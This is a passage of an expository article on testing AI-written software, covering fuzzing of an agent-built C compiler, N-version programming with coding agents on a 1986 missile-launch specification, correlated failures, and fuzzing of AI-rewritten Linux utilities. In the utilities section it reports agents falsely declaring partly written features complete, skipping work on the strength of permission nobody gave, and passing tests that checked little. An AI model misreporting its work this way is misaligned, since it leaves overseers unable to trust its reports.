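| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe kept most of its accuracy in a new language and beat the best simpler method by a small but statistically significant margin. For gpt-oss, neither of the two methods based on the six directions beat the best simpler method by a significant margin. Changing the benchmark reduced performance more than changing the language. When the researchers calibrated Qwen3-Coder's value probe on LiveCodeBench and applied it to BigCodeBench, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.49, no better than guessing.

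Campos and colleagues also used these signs to predict whether the program was correct, regardless of the model's verdict. These predictions transferred better across benchmarks, but largely because they identified hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.89 when the language stayed the same, as high as a probe also given the program. Every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 at ranking different solutions to the same problem in a new language.

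These signs could therefore help a team decide which problems need the most testing, but they are poor at identifying the faulty program among several attempts at one problem. The experiment used Python, C++ and Java, which are all common languages, so it does not show whether the signs would work in a language like Gleam.

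## An AI-written C compiler tested with random programs

Writing a C compiler is a familiar task for a language model, because many C compilers are public. A compiler translates source code into machine code, so each of its inputs is a program, and the rare inputs are programs that combine language features in unusual ways. If the compiler crashes, the developer notices at once. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) points out that a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces incorrect machine code, can go unnoticed until the application fails in production. Reviewers of the application's source code can't see the fault, because that code is correct.

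### How the agents built it

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust, known as Claude's C Compiler (CCC). Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Each one picked a task, wrote a small file to stop the others from taking it, merged its changes and began again in a new session.

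Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, and designed new tests when he saw the agents repeating a mistake. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent worked on a different small project, such as SQLite or the language Lua.

The work on the Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents, because they all ran into the same bug. Carlini used GCC, the long-established free compiler, as an oracle. A test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel worked, CCC had compiled its share correctly. If it didn't, the program recompiled some of CCC's files with GCC and tested the kernel again, which narrowed down the files CCC had compiled incorrectly.

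Carlini reports that CCC can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. He also says that it needs GCC for part of the start-up code on x86 processors, can't build every project, and produces slower machine code than GCC does with all optimisation switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

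A human wrote one paragraph of *Claude's C Compiler*, the GitHub page for Anthropic's project, advising against using the code and warning that nobody has validated it for correctness and that the documentation may be wrong. Claude wrote the rest, including a list of projects that compile and pass their own tests, among them PostgreSQL with all 237 regression tests.

An independent trial, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), confirmed some of this. SQLite compiled with CCC gave correct results on every query, but a benchmark that took 10 seconds with unoptimised GCC took over two hours. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files of the kernel without an error, but its linker, which joins the compiled files into one program, then failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini's demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker. The trial also describes the first bug report on GitHub, which was that the "hello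 world" example from the project's own page did not compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu because CCC did not look in the right folders for two standard files. The example is a very common program, but a compiler's input also includes the files on the machine where it runs.

### Random programs with a definite answer

Csmith and YARPGen are compiler fuzzers from John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah. The random programs they generate must follow C's grammar, or the compiler will reject them. The programs must also avoid operations whose result C leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large. A compiler may do anything with a program that performs such an operation, so the program has no correct output to check.

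Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and describe how Csmith avoids them. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, picking each statement or expression from a table of probabilities and dropping it if it fails a safety check. It also wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that test the numbers first. The finished program prints a checksum of its global variables.

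Csmith can't predict that checksum, so the tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums, a method called differential testing. Yang and colleagues had never seen even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but CCC may be less independent than the compilers they tested. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) argues that Claude effectively translated into Rust large parts of GCC and LLVM, the other major free compiler system, which Lattner created. If CCC had inherited a fault from GCC, a comparison with GCC alone would not reveal it.

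YARPGen works out the value of every variable while it generates a program. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* that this is possible because the generated code has no loops, apart from an experimental feature. When an operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a similar safe one, such as *a* − *b* when *a* + *b* would overflow. YARPGen could therefore give the correct output in advance, but Livinskii and colleagues preferred differential testing, because a tester has to shrink a failing program to find the fault, and most cuts would also change the expected answer.

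Regehr (2026) became curious about CCC after seeing on GitHub that it had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs in a first small test. With samples this small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 8% to 22% for Csmith and 2% to 11% for YARPGen.

A failure rate of 14% is compatible with passing 99% of a test suite, because random programs are long and each contains many operations that could go wrong. If a compiler mistranslated one operation in 10,000, independently each time, about 14% of programs with 1,500 operations would contain at least one error. (These figures are invented.)

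Human-written compilers provide a rough comparison. Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through old releases of GCC and LLVM. The GCC releases miscompiled between 0.005% and 0.043% of them, LLVM 2.4 miscompiled 7.5%, and LLVM 2.8 miscompiled 0.0002%. CCC's rate was far higher than that of any of the GCC releases, but only about twice that of LLVM 2.4. Their tests used an earlier version of Csmith and several optimisation settings, so only the large differences mean much.

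### Dividing by three

Regehr connected YARPGen to CCC and reduced each failing program with C-Vise, a tool that keeps deleting code for as long as the failure remains. One of the reduced programs centres on this calculation, shown here without the code around it:

```
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The variable `a` is an unsigned 32-bit number, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The word `long` makes the 3 a 64-bit number on 64-bit Linux. C therefore requires the compiler to widen `a` to 64 bits without changing its value before dividing. The quotient is about 1,119,164,001.67, and C drops the fraction. The rest of Regehr's program combines the result with zero, which leaves it unchanged, and prints it, so the output should be 1119164001.

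A signed 32-bit number uses the same 32 binary digits to represent a different range, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The signed and unsigned values are the same when the first digit is 0, but the signed value is lower by 4,294,967,296 when it is 1. If read as signed, `a` would therefore be −937,475,291, and dividing that by 3 would give −312,491,763.

Values of `a` up to 2,147,483,647 would not expose this misreading, because they are the same under both readings. A test suite could divide thousands of unsigned numbers by 3 and pass every time if they were all in the lower half of the range, as most everyday quantities such as counters and lengths are. YARPGen deliberately generates many constants near the largest signed value, as well as others from the whole range.

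Regehr does not give the wrong number that CCC's version printed. A misreading is one possible cause, and a faulty shortcut for division is another. Division is slow, so compilers often replace it with multiplication. To divide by 3, a compiler can multiply by 1,431,655,766 and discard the last 32 binary digits of the product. This gives the correct answer for every value from 0 to 2,147,483,647, but for 3,357,492,005 it gives 1,119,164,002, which is too high by one. One of the faults Regehr found was in how CCC chose such a shortcut, although he doesn't link it to this program.

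Large values alone were probably not enough to cause a failure. Encryption code uses them constantly, and the project's page lists two encryption libraries, libsodium and mbedTLS, as passing their own tests. In Regehr's example, the compiler also has to combine a 32-bit unsigned value with a 64-bit signed one.

### The eleven faults

Regehr does not program in Rust and did not try to understand CCC's code. He gave each reduced program to OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex, which comes from a different company than the model that wrote CCC, and asked it to fix the fault and add a regression test, which fails if the same fault returns. Then he ran YARPGen again. The failures stopped after 11 fixes. The table groups the fixes using the model's own descriptions.

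| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening a 64-bit operation when this changes the result | 4 | CCC turned a 64-bit shift into a 32-bit one without checking that the shift distance was valid for 32 bits |
| Converting between integer types incorrectly | 3 | A conversion from unsigned to signed left the upper half of a 64-bit register unchanged |
| Calculating constants incorrectly during compilation | 2 | CCC could treat the unsigned constant `-8u`, which is 4,294,967,288, as −8 |
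| Choosing an invalid shortcut for division | 1 | CCC assumed that large unsigned values fit in a signed 32-bit number |
| Merging a comparison with a later jump | 1 | The jump could depend on the wrong value if the program had loaded another one in between |

All but the last concern the width or sign of an integer. Regehr thinks most of the 11 are mistakes a programmer would make by writing a compiler without reading the C standard closely. He doesn't think his group ever found such a bug in GCC, and recalls perhaps one or two in Clang, LLVM's C compiler, which the group began testing very early in its development. In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds faults in the optimiser, the part that rewrites code to run faster.

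The faults were basic, but by the model's descriptions, seven of the 11 were in CCC's optimisation passes, which are meant to improve the code. Users of most compilers can avoid such faults by turning optimisation off. CCC accepts the usual optimisation settings but runs the same passes for all of them, so turning the passes off takes a separate switch, `CCC_DISABLE_PASSES`. A tester could also use this switch to compare CCC's optimised and unoptimised output.

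The repair loop went badly wrong once, when C-Vise reduced a failing program to one with undefined behaviour. Such a program has no single correct output, so the test did not establish a fault, but the model tried to fix one anyway. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. His only other guidance to the model was to give it the reduced programs and let it use GCC and LLVM for reference. He had half expected clumsy patches that made the compiler more chaotic and was impressed not to get them, but he claims only that the fixes seem to work.

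### Two clean nights

After the 11th fix, Regehr ran about 200,000 new YARPGen programs overnight, and the compiler miscompiled none of them. At the original rate of 5%, it would have miscompiled about 10,000. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs, and it miscompiled none of those either. The Csmith result is more impressive because he had used only YARPGen to find the faults. If the fixes had worked only for YARPGen's style of program, many of the Csmith programs would probably still have failed.

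For either run, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3/200,000 on the failure probability. With 95% confidence, the repaired compiler miscompiles fewer than about one in 67,000 programs from that generator. The bound is valid because the programs were new and the model had not used them to make its fixes. It is below the rate that Yang and colleagues measured for GCC 4.5, about one in 18,500, but GCC optimises far more aggressively and so has many more chances to miscompile a program.

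The bound applies only to programs drawn from the same generator with the same settings. The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. The first version of YARPGen, which Regehr used, leaves out pointer arithmetic and has very limited support for loops and floating-point numbers. A control program that calculates with floating-point sensor readings is therefore largely outside what these tests covered. C programs can also mark a variable as atomic so that several threads can share it safely. According to CCC's page, the compiler treats such a variable as an ordinary one, a fault these tests would be unlikely to find.

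Livinskii and colleagues explain that every generator has biases that eventually stop it from finding new bugs in a given compiler, even if bugs remain. After Csmith had apparently reached this point with GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many bugs, and YARPGen found 83 new ones in GCC and 62 in LLVM. About 10% of the LLVM bugs were also reported independently, so some of them mattered outside the laboratory.

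Regehr concludes that CCC isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers, because it had basic faults and undoubtedly has more that the two generators can't reach. But he also concludes that 11 fixes were enough to make it look correct on the part of C that the generators cover. He stresses that this was not guaranteed, because the agents could have produced a compiler so specialised to its original tests that its basic design could not handle C in general.

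Two weeks earlier, Lattner had read the source code, found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, and predicted that CCC would not generalise well beyond its test suite. The first fuzzing results support his prediction for the original version. But 11 local repairs then removed every failure that 400,000 random programs could detect, which should not have been possible if the design itself were the problem. His prediction may still hold for the features that neither generator uses.

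Axon, another agent-written compiler, followed a similar pattern. Its development had relied on one small set of benchmarks. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested it on new random inputs, most of which revealed a fault or made the compiler's built-in checker reject an optimisation. After an agent made a small number of repairs, new inputs did neither. Rinard concludes that the agent had left isolated faults and had not fitted the compiler to its benchmarks. Axon's initial failure rate isn't comparable with CCC's, because when the checker rejects an optimisation, Axon skips it and still compiles the program correctly.

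### Programs that should not compile

Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so they can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, by someone who has written industrial compilers and a book on the C standard, tested the original CCC on both kinds. CCC handled rarely used features well, including complex numbers, awkward scoping rules and preprocessor oddities. Its source code was surprisingly well organised, and searches for a selection of its comments found no matches elsewhere.

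But CCC failed to report many errors that the C standard requires a compiler to detect. It accepted arithmetic on whole structures, which has no meaning in C, and repeated declarations of the same name in the same scope. This gap is serious in safety-critical work because compiler errors are often the first check on a programmer's mistakes.

Shape of Code suggests that the training data are responsible, because published source code normally compiles and so contains few such errors. Another possible explanation is the format of the project's own tests. Each test compiles and runs a C program, then compares its output and exit code with the expected ones. This format cannot test whether the compiler rejects an invalid program, so an agent working to pass those tests had little reason to write the missing checks.

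The same examination found code in the compiler for a standard optimisation, which avoids calculating the same expression twice, but the machine code it generated for a few trial programs showed no sign of it. Tests that compare only a program's output can't reveal this either, because the output is the same with or without the optimisation.

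## Forty-eight AI-written versions of a missile-launch decision program

Comparing compilers exposes faults only because unrelated compilers seldom give the same wrong answer. N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, relies on a similar assumption. Separate programmers write N versions of a program from one specification, and in service the system follows the majority, as in the three-version scheme that Butler and Finelli examined.

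N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Coding agents have removed most of that cost, but voting still helps only if the versions fail on different inputs.

### Why voting needs independent failures

Suppose each of three versions fails with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, exactly two versions fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³, so

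P(majority fails) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.0004, the result is about one failure in two million inputs, more than 800 times better than a single version.

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. A single version then fails on one input in 2,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 4 million. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 4,000.

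David Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave a general version of this argument in 1985. Let *θ* be the share of all possible versions that fail on a given input. Then, averaging over inputs,

P(two versions both fail) = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Independence predicts only the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rare in practice.

### Twenty-seven student programs

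In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on human programmers. They gave 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the specification of a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including the intermediate results. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of the 241 values differed from those of a reference program.

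Before accepting a program, Knight and Leveson ran it on 200 random inputs. They drew a new set for each program, because testing every program on the same set might have removed a shared fault from all of them. They then ran all 27 accepted programs on the same one million random inputs.

Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and two of those inputs each caused eight versions to fail. According to The Shape of Code's calculation, only 127 joint failures would be expected if the versions failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California also failed on all 323. Given how often each program failed, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3 if their failures were independent.

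Some shared failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these values. One of their programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. But programs with the same mistake do not necessarily fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results once a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that apparently different mistakes in the same set of programs also produced correlated failures, because certain inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution.

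Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but not that it is useless. They advised against using it where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

### The same specification for coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment forty years later, using the original specification word for word. They paired five agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to small open models. Each pairing wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for 69 attempts in total. The agents received 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing decimal numbers, much as the students had. The researchers judged the attempts against a new reference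 program in Python, which they checked separately with 82 tests.

Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed a screening test of 200 random inputs. Of the other 21, 12 never produced the required file, five crashed immediately, and only four were rejected for giving a wrong answer. The Shape of Code notes that the rejected agents had no chance to correct their code.

The 48 accepted versions then ran on one million random inputs. This table sets the results beside those of 1986.

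| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but the comparison is loose. The Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 study, and suggests that the use of students may explain this. The two experiments generated their inputs with different programs. The specification has also been public for decades, so it, or solutions to it, may have been in the models' training data.

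### Faults that pass 200 tests

Many of the faulty versions failed on 419 of the million inputs. The chance that such a version passes 200 random tests is

(1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

so the screen would miss the fault about 92% of the time. Even the worst version, with its 10,469 failures, had about a 12% chance of passing. By the 3/*n* rule, 200 clean tests show only that the failure probability is below 1.5%, and the worst version's was 1.05%. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million, the researchers would have needed about 7,200 tests.

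Knight and Leveson defended their screen as a realistic amount of testing. Each random input represents an unusual event on the radar, and staging 200 such events for a real tracking system would be expensive. They estimated that a million inputs correspond to about twenty years of service if an unusual event occurs every ten minutes. At that rate, a version with 419 failures would fail about once every two and a half weeks.

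### Expected and observed joint failures

Ron and colleagues calculated the expected number of joint failures by the 1986 method. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the million inputs on which version *i* failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₄₈)

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum, over all 48 versions, of the chance that this version fails and the other 47 do not. The chance of two or more failures is whatever remains:

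P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Multiplying by one million inputs gives 115.36. Because the failure rates are small, adding up the expected overlaps of all 1,128 pairs gives almost the same number. For example, two versions that each fail on 419 inputs have an expected overlap of 419 × 419 / 1,000,000, or about 0.18 inputs. The worst version fails so often that the pairs that include it account for about 85 of the 115.

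The observed number was 429. The z-statistic measures how far that is from the expected number, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (429 − 115.36) / √115.36 ≈ 29.2

Anything above about 2.6 would be enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. For the student programs, z was 100.5.

The z-statistic does not measure how many different faults the versions shared. The published counts imply that 18 of the 21 faulty versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others failed together on about ten. One shared fault therefore accounts for nearly all of the 429 joint failures.

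Changing the programming language or the agent did little to prevent it. The 21 faulty versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Eighty-one of those matching pairs used two different languages, and 87 came from two different agents. Within each language, the number of joint failures was again 419, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. (The Shape of Code's recount gives slightly different figures for each language but leads to the same conclusion.)

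Shortly before these results appeared, the British software engineer Thomas (2026) warned of this in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, part of a mailing-list discussion of another paper. He wrote that Knight and Leveson had attributed the errors that human programmers shared to similar teaching, and that several language models might have a similar weakness.

### The wrong circle

A geometry mistake caused the 419 failures. Condition 9 is true if some three points, a set number of places apart in the list, cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 includes the same check. A correct program has to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points.

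A triangle's circumcircle is also its smallest enclosing circle if every angle is smaller than 90 degrees. If one angle is larger than 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) form a very flat triangle whose longest side is 4. A circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) passes through the first two points and contains the third.

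The centre of the circumcircle must be equally far from all three points. It lies at (2, *y*) by symmetry, where

2² + *y*² = (*y* − 0.5)²

This gives *y* = −3.75 and a radius of √(4 + 14.0625) = 4.25.

| | Radius | Do the points fit in a circle of radius 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest enclosing circle | 2 | Yes |
| Circumcircle | 4.25 | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's Pascal version comes close to the right answer. It first checks whether any two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. Here the diameter is 6 and the greatest distance is 4, so the points pass. That check is enough for a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, but the program goes on to calculate the circumcircle, finds that its radius of 4.25 is more than the permitted 3, and wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

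The fault affects so few inputs because it matters only when the limit lies between the two radii. Other points can also hide it, because condition 9 is true if any suitable set of three points fails to fit. One widely scattered set makes the answer "true" however the program handles the rest. Conditions 9 and 14 use spaced-out points, which leaves fewer sets of three to hide the mistake. This may explain why the failures appeared mainly in those conditions and not in condition 2, which applies the same test to consecutive points.

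### An angle measured two ways

A few failures are more plausibly the specification's fault. Condition 3 is true when three consecutive points bend away from a straight line by more than a given amount, *ε*, meaning that the angle at the middle point is less than π − *ε* or greater than π + *ε*, in radians. The specification allows the programmer to measure the angle in either direction, since the two rules mirror each other. But it also requires every comparison to use only six significant digits.

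Suppose, again with invented figures, that *ε* is 3 and the angle is 0.141591. One program compares the angle with π − 3, which is 0.141593 to six digits. The angle is smaller, so the program reports that the condition is true. Another program measures the angle the other way round, gets 6.141594, and compares it with π + 3, or 6.141593. To six digits both numbers are 6.14159, so the program treats them as equal and reports that the condition is false.

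Versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in this way on conditions 3 and 10. The oracle marked their answers wrong because the reference program measures the angle in the other direction, but a programmer could reasonably read the text either way.

Ron and colleagues' own analysis does not support blaming the specification for the main fault, although they write that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in it. The specification asks whether three points can lie "within or on a circle" of a stated radius. That question is hard but not ambiguous, and using the circumcircle is the wrong way to answer it. Their other examples are also mostly coding errors, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the specification asks for the distance to the whole line. Knight and Leveson likewise blamed none of the shared faults in the student programs on the specification, which an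 earlier experiment had helped them to correct. A clearer specification would therefore not have prevented most of the joint failures, although a worked example with a flat triangle might have.

### What voting gained

The 48 versions can form 17,296 groups of three. Ron and colleagues calculated how each group would have done on the million inputs, counting a failure whenever at least two members failed.

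| | Single versions | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the mean by about two-thirds. If failures had been independent, the mean for groups of three would have been about 0.3, so the shared fault removed nearly all of voting's theoretical benefit.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program. The worst version accounts for 218 of the mean of 387 failures per version. On at least 10,040 of the inputs where it failed, no other version did, so any two others would outvote it. Discarding that version would have lowered the mean for single versions to 173, not far above the 131 that voting achieved.

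Voting can't correct the circle fault when two of the three versions have it. Eighteen of the 48 versions failed on those 419 inputs, so 5,406 groups of three (31%) contain at least two of them and fail on all 419. The share of failing groups falls slowly as groups get larger. About 27% of groups of five would contain three or more of the 18. If more than half of the versions had shared the fault, voting would have made the average result worse, because the correct versions would usually be outvoted.

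The 11,844 groups that never failed aren't proof of very high reliability either. A million inputs without a failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about three per million. To claim a lower rate, engineers would have to assume that the versions fail independently, with the risk that Butler and Finelli described.

### Random points and real radar tracks

The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination, so it can't show how different a second attempt by the same agent would have been. Its inputs were spread evenly over the permitted range and did not follow an operational profile. The Shape of Code drew the radar points from distributions that favour certain areas, which changed the average distance between points and therefore how often a program would detect a missile.

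How often the circle fault causes a failure also depends on the choice of inputs. Echoes from one moving object would lie along its path, and three points on a nearly straight path form a flat triangle like the one above, whose circumcircle is far too large. Failures could therefore be much more common in real use than 419 in a million. They could also be rarer if the radius limits in use were well outside the range between the two circles' radii. An error in any of the 240 intermediate values also counts as a failure, so a failure doesn't always change the launch decision.

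### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, but none of the largest. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge-case tests, which use boundary values or unusual structures. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

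They then compared the programs in pairs. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For example, if each fails two of ten tests, the expected number of shared failures is 0.4. If both fail the same two tests, their z-score is 3, the highest possible with ten tests.

The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04, and 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39 and the share to 72%. Nogueira and colleagues take this as a sign that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. Part of the rise comes from the measure, because the highest possible score, √(*T* − 1), increases with the number of tests *T* and is about 4.4 with 21 tests. As a fraction of the maximum, the average rose only from about 0.68 to 0.77.

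Voting helped less in the study by Nogueira and colleagues than in the missile experiment. They count a group as correct on a problem only if its majority passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The groups achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from one model achieved only 24% to 27%. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A team with one clearly better model may therefore gain nothing by adding others.

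The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different failures can have the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without examining how its contents were arranged. On another, many programs used a long loop where a short formula would do, and timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

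Contest problems are small, and some may have been in the models' training data. But they have precise specifications and one correct output for each input, so ambiguity can't explain much of the overlap. Evidence from both studies suggests that a mixture of models is better than repeated attempts by one model, but neither comes close to independence.

### Disagreement without an oracle

The votes can also serve as a differential test. If the specification permits only one correct output, any disagreement means that at least one program is wrong.

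Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let *E* be the chance that a program a model writes for a task gives a wrong output on a random input, and let *I* be the chance that two such programs disagree on it. They can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, so

*I* ≤ *E* + *E* = 2*E*

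If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 5%. But low disagreement doesn't limit the error rate. Programs that all contain the same fault give the same wrong outputs, so *I* can be zero when *E* is large.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Disagreement between the programs' outputs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. On the MBPP tasks with no disagreement, the average error was 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%, while the cost of the whole benchmark rose from under $2 to $44.

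The method produces no false alarms as long as each input has exactly one correct output. The two ways of measuring an angle break that condition, because both programs follow the specification and still disagree. Investigating the disagreement would still be useful, because an engineer would find a fault in the requirement.

In the missile experiment, treating any disagreement between versions as a warning would often have revealed the circle fault where voting failed. Of the 5,406 groups of three that fail on the 419 inputs, only 816 consist entirely of versions with the fault. In the other 4,590, two versions with the fault outvote one that gives the right answer, and their disagreement would have triggered the warning.

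Knight and Leveson describe real systems that work this way with just two programs. On the Airbus A310, if the outputs of the two programs that control the slats and flaps keep differing, the system is disconnected, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to continue safely. In a Swedish railway system, differing outputs turn the signals red. This works because stopping a train or disconnecting the flap control is safe. A missile-defence program has no such safe option, since either launching or holding back could be disastrous.

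## Ten Linux utilities rewritten by an AI agent and fuzzed

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) compared AI-written code with the latest releases of ten Linux utilities. These utilities are a higher standard for human code than the students' programs from 1986, which were a fairly low one. Claude Opus 4.8, working in the agent program Claude Code, wrote its own version of each utility in C. The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, then fuzzed both versions and traced every crash or hang to its cause. They counted 19 failures in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions.

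### From the manual to finished code

The agents worked from each utility's manual. The researchers did not let them read the original's source code or run it, and divided the work into five stages:

1. An agent lists every behaviour that the manual describes and writes tests for each item. If the utility has public tests, the agent adds those.
2. An agent designs the program and records each point on which the manual is silent or ambiguous. A second agent criticises the design until it has no further objections.
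3. An agent writes the code one checklist item at a time, running the tests and fixing failures as it goes. Its instructions include rules for secure C.
4. A new agent, which has not seen the coding session, compares the program with the manual. It accepts the program, sends it back for repair or refers an ambiguity to a person.
5. Another new agent looks for memory errors and other security faults, using static analysers and debuggers. The cycle ends when only minor findings remain, or after 20 audits.

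The researchers banned fuzzing in the fifth stage because the agents could have used it to remove the faults that the final test was meant to count.

### What people decided

A human operator resolved the ambiguities that the agents reported in the second and fourth stages. More ambiguities came up during coding, when features interacted. Some manuals contradicted themselves, some public tests required undocumented behaviour, and some original utilities did not do what their manuals described. If neither the manual nor the tests settled a question, the operator could run the same input on the original utility and decide which behaviour to follow, so the agents had indirect access to the original as an oracle.

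The operator also had to check the agents' claims. Agents declared partly written features complete and skipped others, citing permission that nobody had given. The AI version of `less`, which displays text a page at a time, accepted eleven options that had no effect. The fault remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

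The problem was worst in `make`, which builds software from source code. The AI version passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 conformance audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. These builds were much closer to how `make` is used in practice than tests derived from its manual. Adding the missing features took about another week. Shafique and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on large agent-written programs is checking the code rather than writing it.

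### Black-box and coverage-guided fuzzing

A black-box fuzzer generates inputs without information about what happens inside the program. The researchers prepared 4,280 random inputs, totaling about 12 gigabytes and ranging from under a kilobyte to 100 megabytes. Some contained arbitrary bytes and others only printable characters. Each command-line option in a chosen set had a 50% chance of being switched on.

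Miller has used this method since 1988. The previous study, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021), found that the method still made 9 of 74 Linux utilities crash or hang.

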